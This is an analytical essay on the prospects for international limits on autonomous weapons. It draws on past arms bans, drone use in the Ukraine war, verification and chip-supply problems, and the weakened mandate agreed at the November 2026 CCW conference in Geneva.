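Germany released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, and by 1918 all the major armies on the Western Front were firing gas shells. No army gave up gas during the war, and governments banned the use of chemical weapons only in 1925, in the Geneva Protocol. Many governments reserved the right to use gas if it was used against them. Italy joined the protocol but used mustard gas in Ethiopia a decade later. In the Second World War, the European armies kept large stocks of gas but hardly used them against each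 other. Fear of retaliation probably restrained them more than the protocol did, and gas worked poorly against soldiers with masks. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also banned production and stockpiles, and in 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stockpiles that members had declared.

The war in Ukraine is also testing the ban on chemical weapons. In October 2025, Lithuania told a UN committee on behalf of a large group of countries that Ukraine had documented almost 11,000 cases of Russia using riot control agents and other toxic chemicals, according to the meeting transcript. Russia is a member of the convention, which forbids even tear gas as a method of warfare. If the Ukrainian count is roughly right, Russian units routinely break the ban. But neither army shells the other with mustard gas or nerve agents, which both would have to fear without the ban and the stigma.

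Anti-personnel mines are a harder test because they are cheap and work well. Canada invited other governments in October 1996 to agree on a ban, and 122 states signed the Ottawa Convention 14 months later. More than 160 states eventually joined and together destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. Russia, China and the United States stayed out. Ukraine joined, although it had inherited millions of mines from the Soviet Union.

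The convention has since lost members because of this war. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice of withdrawal in 2025, each citing the threat from Russia, and all five were out by February 2026. Ukraine announced that it was leaving too, and then that it was suspending its obligations. The convention has no provision for suspension, and a member that withdraws during a war stays bound until the war ends. Ukrainian crews lay such mines anyway, as they did in Khartia's attack on the howitzer.

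These withdrawals are the best historical evidence that armies will not give up useful weapons in wartime. The five countries were not even at war when they left. They had kept the ban while an invasion seemed unlikely, and withdrew once they thought they might need mines to stop one. A government in the same position could leave a treaty on autonomous weapons just as easily. But about 160 states stayed in, including many with old conflicts of their own, and the five had spent years without stocks or production. A ban can therefore still keep a weapon out of most of the world's arsenals, even if the states along one frontier abandon it.

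Governments banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely. A 1995 CCW protocol prohibits laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, and Russia, Ukraine and the United States have all accepted it. The protocol doesn't ban laser rangefinders, which can also damage eyes, because they aren't designed to blind. The ban was easier to agree on because no army depended on blinding lasers, and it's too late to ban autonomous weapons under the same conditions.

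The failure of a 1936 rule on submarine warfare is at least as relevant. The rule, set out in a protocol signed in London, required a submarine to put a merchant ship's crew in safety before sinking the ship. Germany accepted the rule but soon ignored it in the Second World War, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. A submarine that surfaces to rescue sailors loses the concealment that makes it useful. Requiring a person to approve every strike, even when jamming has cut the link, would similarly remove the main military reason for autonomy.

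The claim about wartime is therefore too sweeping, but much of it is true. Armies have given up useful weapons, but mostly between wars. They have kept to limits best when they lost little by obeying them or risked retaliation by breaking them.

### Rules that inspectors cannot check in advance

Cold War treaties let inspectors count missiles and look inside silos. Inspectors would learn much less from opening a warehouse of attack drones. The Azov officer's account suggests that a drone that follows the rule may differ from one that breaks it only in a setting, which a technician could change after the inspectors left. Armies would also refuse to show outsiders the software, because anyone who knows how a drone recognises trucks can work out how to disguise them.

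This objection is strong against a ban on possessing drones that could choose their own targets, but weaker against rules about how armies use them. The laws of war already require soldiers to spare prisoners and gunners to avoid hospitals, though no inspector checks in advance that they will. Investigators look for breaches afterwards, using orders, witnesses, intercepted calls and wreckage, and they miss many. Governments still find such rules worth having, partly because most soldiers follow orders and a lawful army writes its orders to match the rules.

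Wreckage can reveal more about a drone than an inspection would, as the target lists in captured V2Us show. If a treaty banned software that selects people, the word "soldier" in a target list would be a reason to investigate but not proof of a breach, because software may also need to recognise people to avoid them.

A campaign of illegal strikes would be hard to hide, even though a single one would probably go unnoticed. If Russia launches 30 drones a day that select their own targets, the low end of the reported range, that is 900 a month. If investigators could recover and read the computers from only one in a hundred of those drones, they would still have nine a month to examine.

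An army that wants to prove its compliance could have each drone's control station record the video, the time and the operator's approval for every strike, then compute a short code, known as a hash, from the file. The army would send only the code to an outside body and keep the file secret. If somebody later questioned the strike, the army could give the file to investigators, who would compute the code again. Any change to the file would produce a different code, so it would be hard to invent an approval afterwards. But a recorded approval doesn't show that the operator looked at the target, and a government that means to cheat would not join the scheme.

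### Chips that anyone can buy

The point about cheap parts is largely right. Nvidia makes Jetson computers, the kind found in Russian wrecks, for robots, cameras and university laboratories. American and European export rules forbid selling such electronics to Russia, but a thousand of these computers would fit in the boot of a car, and a trader in a third country can buy them openly and send them on.

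Higher prices would not stop a government either. At 50 launches a day, the high end of the reported range, Russia would need about 18,250 computers a year. If each cost $500, the total would be around $9 million, and smugglers could charge three times that without making the weapon unaffordable. The object-recognition software is free. Export controls can cause delays and force engineers to redesign a drone around whatever chip they can get, but they can't keep the technology away from an army of Russia's size.

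But governments rarely enforce limits on weapons by controlling every ingredient. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows water companies to buy chlorine by the tonne because it bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose. Most countries have banned anti-personnel mines, even though a simple one costs a few dollars and needs no chip. Cheap parts matter much more if the aim is to keep autonomous weapons from militias and criminals, who sign no treaties. It may already be too late to do that, even if governments reach an agreement in Geneva.

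### What governments wanted in Geneva

The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW opened on 16 November 2026 and ended before dawn on 21 November. Support for negotiations had grown quickly before the conference. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the expert group's draft a sufficient basis for negotiating. A year later, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, these included 66 of the convention's 128 parties.

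Two proposals set timetables for such negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) that the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the committee dealing with the issue, proposed 30 days over two years and a draft by 2028. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) reports that a coalition of 50 states, including France and Germany, also asked for a strict negotiating mandate.

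Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST describes the 98 more cautiously, as states "supporting or open to" negotiating one. Some of this support was lukewarm, and a government can support negotiations while hoping for a weak outcome. Turkey's delegate had told the expert group in September that its draft would be "a solid basis" for further work, according to a United Nations transcript. But in November, the Guardian counted Turkey, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and South Korea among the countries that resisted a binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement.

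The United States and Russia gave different reasons for opposing a binding mandate. Washington preferred voluntary norms and wanted five years to sort out a mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's summary. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already govern these weapons. On 4 September, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that diplomats doubted the expert group would agree on anything. The group did agree that day, but the two governments had removed provisions on ethics and oversight from the draft, according to a Washington Post investigation cited in NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026).

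Russia was more obstructive in November. On the first morning it blocked the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). Diplomats had expected this. The day before, Løvold (2026) wrote in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that Russia was likely to challenge the long-standing practice of letting observer organisations, including the European Union, speak. Two years earlier, Russian delegates had similarly held up the rules of procedure until the annual meeting went ahead informally (Varella, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, 2024). Diplomats told the Guardian that the Russians were filibustering, while the Americans were at least looking for a text that everybody could accept.

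Vorontsov (2025), in *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, nonetheless told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee of Moscow's "unwavering commitment" to the convention. That commitment may be sincere, since the convention works by consensus, which gives Russia a veto it would not have elsewhere.

Ukraine's position is harder to establish. Bot Mutiny's summary lists it among the European and NATO countries (although Ukraine is not a NATO member) that "expressed support or willingness for a new protocol". This description is brief and second-hand, and could mean either enthusiasm or polite acquiescence. At the expert group's last session, Ukraine was also reluctant to treat human control as absolute. Most likely, Kyiv would accept a protocol that lets it keep fighting as it does now. Ukraine also risked little by sounding willing, because everybody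 expected Russia to refuse.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the drafting. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but includes enough of the successive wordings for readers to judge them. The table begins with the mandate that governments gave the expert group in 2023, which a United Nations document (2025) quotes.

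| Date | Wording or plan | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" | Parts of a possible text, with its legal nature left open |
| 23 October 2026 | Negotiate a "draft protocol" by 2028 | A binding treaty text |
| 20 November, afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | Mostly restates existing law, with new rules "where appropriate" |
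| 21 November, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | No longer necessarily binding |
| 21 November, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | No mention of negotiating, prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia's chief delegate reportedly told colleagues that Moscow had sent no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. Supporters of a treaty kept offering weaker wording to win the support of Russia and the United States, and gave up the reference to prohibitions and restrictions in the last hours. The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or something voluntary.

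Observers disagree about how bad this outcome is. The Guardian reported that the talks had collapsed, and Stop Killer Robots, which had asked for much more, called the result a "watered-down mandate". The Swiss foreign ministry, which had an interest in defending the conference because its ambassador chaired it, spoke of "a significant step forward" in a press release. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces that release beside a much gloomier Swiss news report. Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026) describes the decision as the start of a path towards an international agreement. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people might see the glass as half empty.

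The wording supports a modest version of the Swiss view, because the new mandate is to produce an instrument rather than just elements of one. The word "elaborate" also has a precedent in UN drafting. In 2019, Russia sponsored the General Assembly resolution that set up a committee "to elaborate a comprehensive international convention" on cybercrime, and five years later the Assembly adopted a binding treaty. But that resolution specified a convention from the start, and the committee could decide by vote. The Geneva mandate does not specify a convention or allow votes, so any government can block the text and then block giving it legal force.

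Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028. The protocol on blinding lasers took 33 months from adoption to entry into force. Even if the countries meet their deadline and adopt a binding protocol in November 2028, at that pace it would take effect around August 2031. If Walrus's forecast is right, drones that choose their own targets will be in wider use by late 2027. A CCW treaty would very likely come too late to shape how this technology first spreads, whether or not it could restrain armies later.

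Governments could agree on a treaty faster by negotiating outside the CCW. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaty banning cluster munitions, told the Guardian that governments can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. The cluster munitions treaty took only that long because its supporters left the CCW and negotiated among themselves. It had 112 members in 2026, according to the *CCM Political Declaration, at the occasion of the Third Review Conference* (2026). But Russia, Ukraine and the United States never joined, and Russia and Ukraine have both fired cluster munitions in this war. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might restrain dozens of other armies, and companies in member countries that supply either side, without binding anyone fighting in Ukraine.

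Strict controls therefore look too late partly because Russia has refused to negotiate them. It could have accepted negotiations in November. A Russian commentator who says the time for controls has passed is partly describing a situation his own government keeps prolonging.

### The case for letting machines choose

Some people think strict controls would be a mistake even if they were still possible, partly on humanitarian grounds. At an earlier CCW session, Russia's delegation praised autonomous weapons as "devoid of weakness inherent in human beings", according to Stop Killer Robots. A frightened soldier may shoot at a figure in a doorway because hesitating could get him killed. An army can risk losing a drone, so programmers could make the drone hold fire whenever the situation is unclear. A machine also wouldn't shoot out of a desire to avenge dead friends.

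The argument that software could spare people whom a pilot would kill could one day be a good one, but nothing published about the war shows that this has happened. The known target lists suggest the opposite, since people chose to put propane tanks and a parcel company on them. Commanders who let crews attack civilians with piloted drones would not programme their machines to spare them. A pilot can at least refuse an order or notice something unexpected, as NC-13's operators did when a cardboard sign appeared above a trench.

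The argument that Ukraine needs these weapons to survive is stronger. Ukraine is short of soldiers and is fighting a larger country. If jamming cuts the link to a drone above a column of Russian armour, a rule requiring human approval would stop the drone from attacking. The case is even clearer for interceptors, because Russia has launched hundreds of Shaheds in a single night and no crew can approve hundreds of interceptions in a few minutes. Civilians would die because of the delay. A ban that Ukraine obeyed and Russia ignored would also help Russia, and Finland and the Baltic states left the mine treaty for much the same reason.

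The ICRC's proposals partly meet this objection because they would still allow weapons that destroy drones and tanks. In August its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called for a binding treaty, as The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. After the November conference, the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate and repeated its demand for "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Better software would not remove its practical worry about targets whose status changes, because a drone could identify a bus more reliably without being able to detect who was inside.

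Stop Killer Robots also objects on moral grounds. It calls reducing people to data "digital dehumanisation" and thinks no machine should decide to kill a person based on a sensor reading. This objection would stand even if the software made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, so it will not persuade someone who cares only about how many innocent people are killed. Nicole van Rooijen, the campaign's director, made a more practical argument after the conference. She said that delaying a binding treaty "puts civilians and humanity at risk" while armies deploy the technology.

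Prosecutors can charge an officer who sends a drone to attack "any vehicle" on a road full of refugees, even though you cannot hold a machine accountable, as quoted in Stanciuc's headline. The same is true of an artillery shell. With a drone, prosecutors would struggle to prove what the officer expected, because he could blame the software for the choice of target. That excuse would be harder to use if he had a legal duty to know what the weapon will search for, where and for how long.

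### Limits that armies might keep

If armies keep to limits that hamper them little, some proposals have much better prospects than others. The table's estimates of how much each proposal would hamper the two armies are judgements based on how they use drones now.

| Limit | What it would stop | What an army would lose | How outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection of people by machines | Drones that hunt infantry without a pilot | Little today, more as the software improves | Target lists in captured computers |
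| Only targets that are military by nature | Machine-selected attacks on fuel stations, civilian-type trucks and parcel vans | Many targets behind the front, unless a person approves them | Target lists and the pattern of strikes |
| Limits on the area and length of a search | Drones that look for targets across a city until they run out of fuel | Some long-range attacks on moving targets | Flight records, maps and fuel |
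| Human approval of every target | All machine selection | Any new target once the link fails | Poorly, except through logs that armies choose to share |

A rule requiring approval for every target resembles the submarine rule of 1936. Ukraine's stated policy comes close to requiring such approval, but reports of tests near Chasiv Yar and in Crimea suggest that Kyiv makes exceptions. An army under heavy jamming would have a strong reason to make more exceptions.

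A rule that let machines select only objects that are military by nature would particularly hurt Ukraine. Its most effective campaign is against supply trucks, many of which look like civilian lorries. Ukrainian crews could still attack these trucks if a person approved each target. Russia would have to stop sending drones to find their own targets at petrol stations, but such attacks may already be illegal if the station serves only civilians.

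The ban on machines that select people looks the most achievable. Neither army depends on such machines, because skilled pilots already kill infantry in large numbers and the software still struggles to tell one side's soldiers from the other's. The ban would allow drones to select vehicles, guns and other drones as targets, and soldiers would die in the vehicles, so it would prevent fewer deaths than people might expect. It will also become harder to agree on as recognition software improves, because generals will resist giving up drones that reliably find riflemen under jamming, just as the countries on Russia's border now refuse to give up mines.
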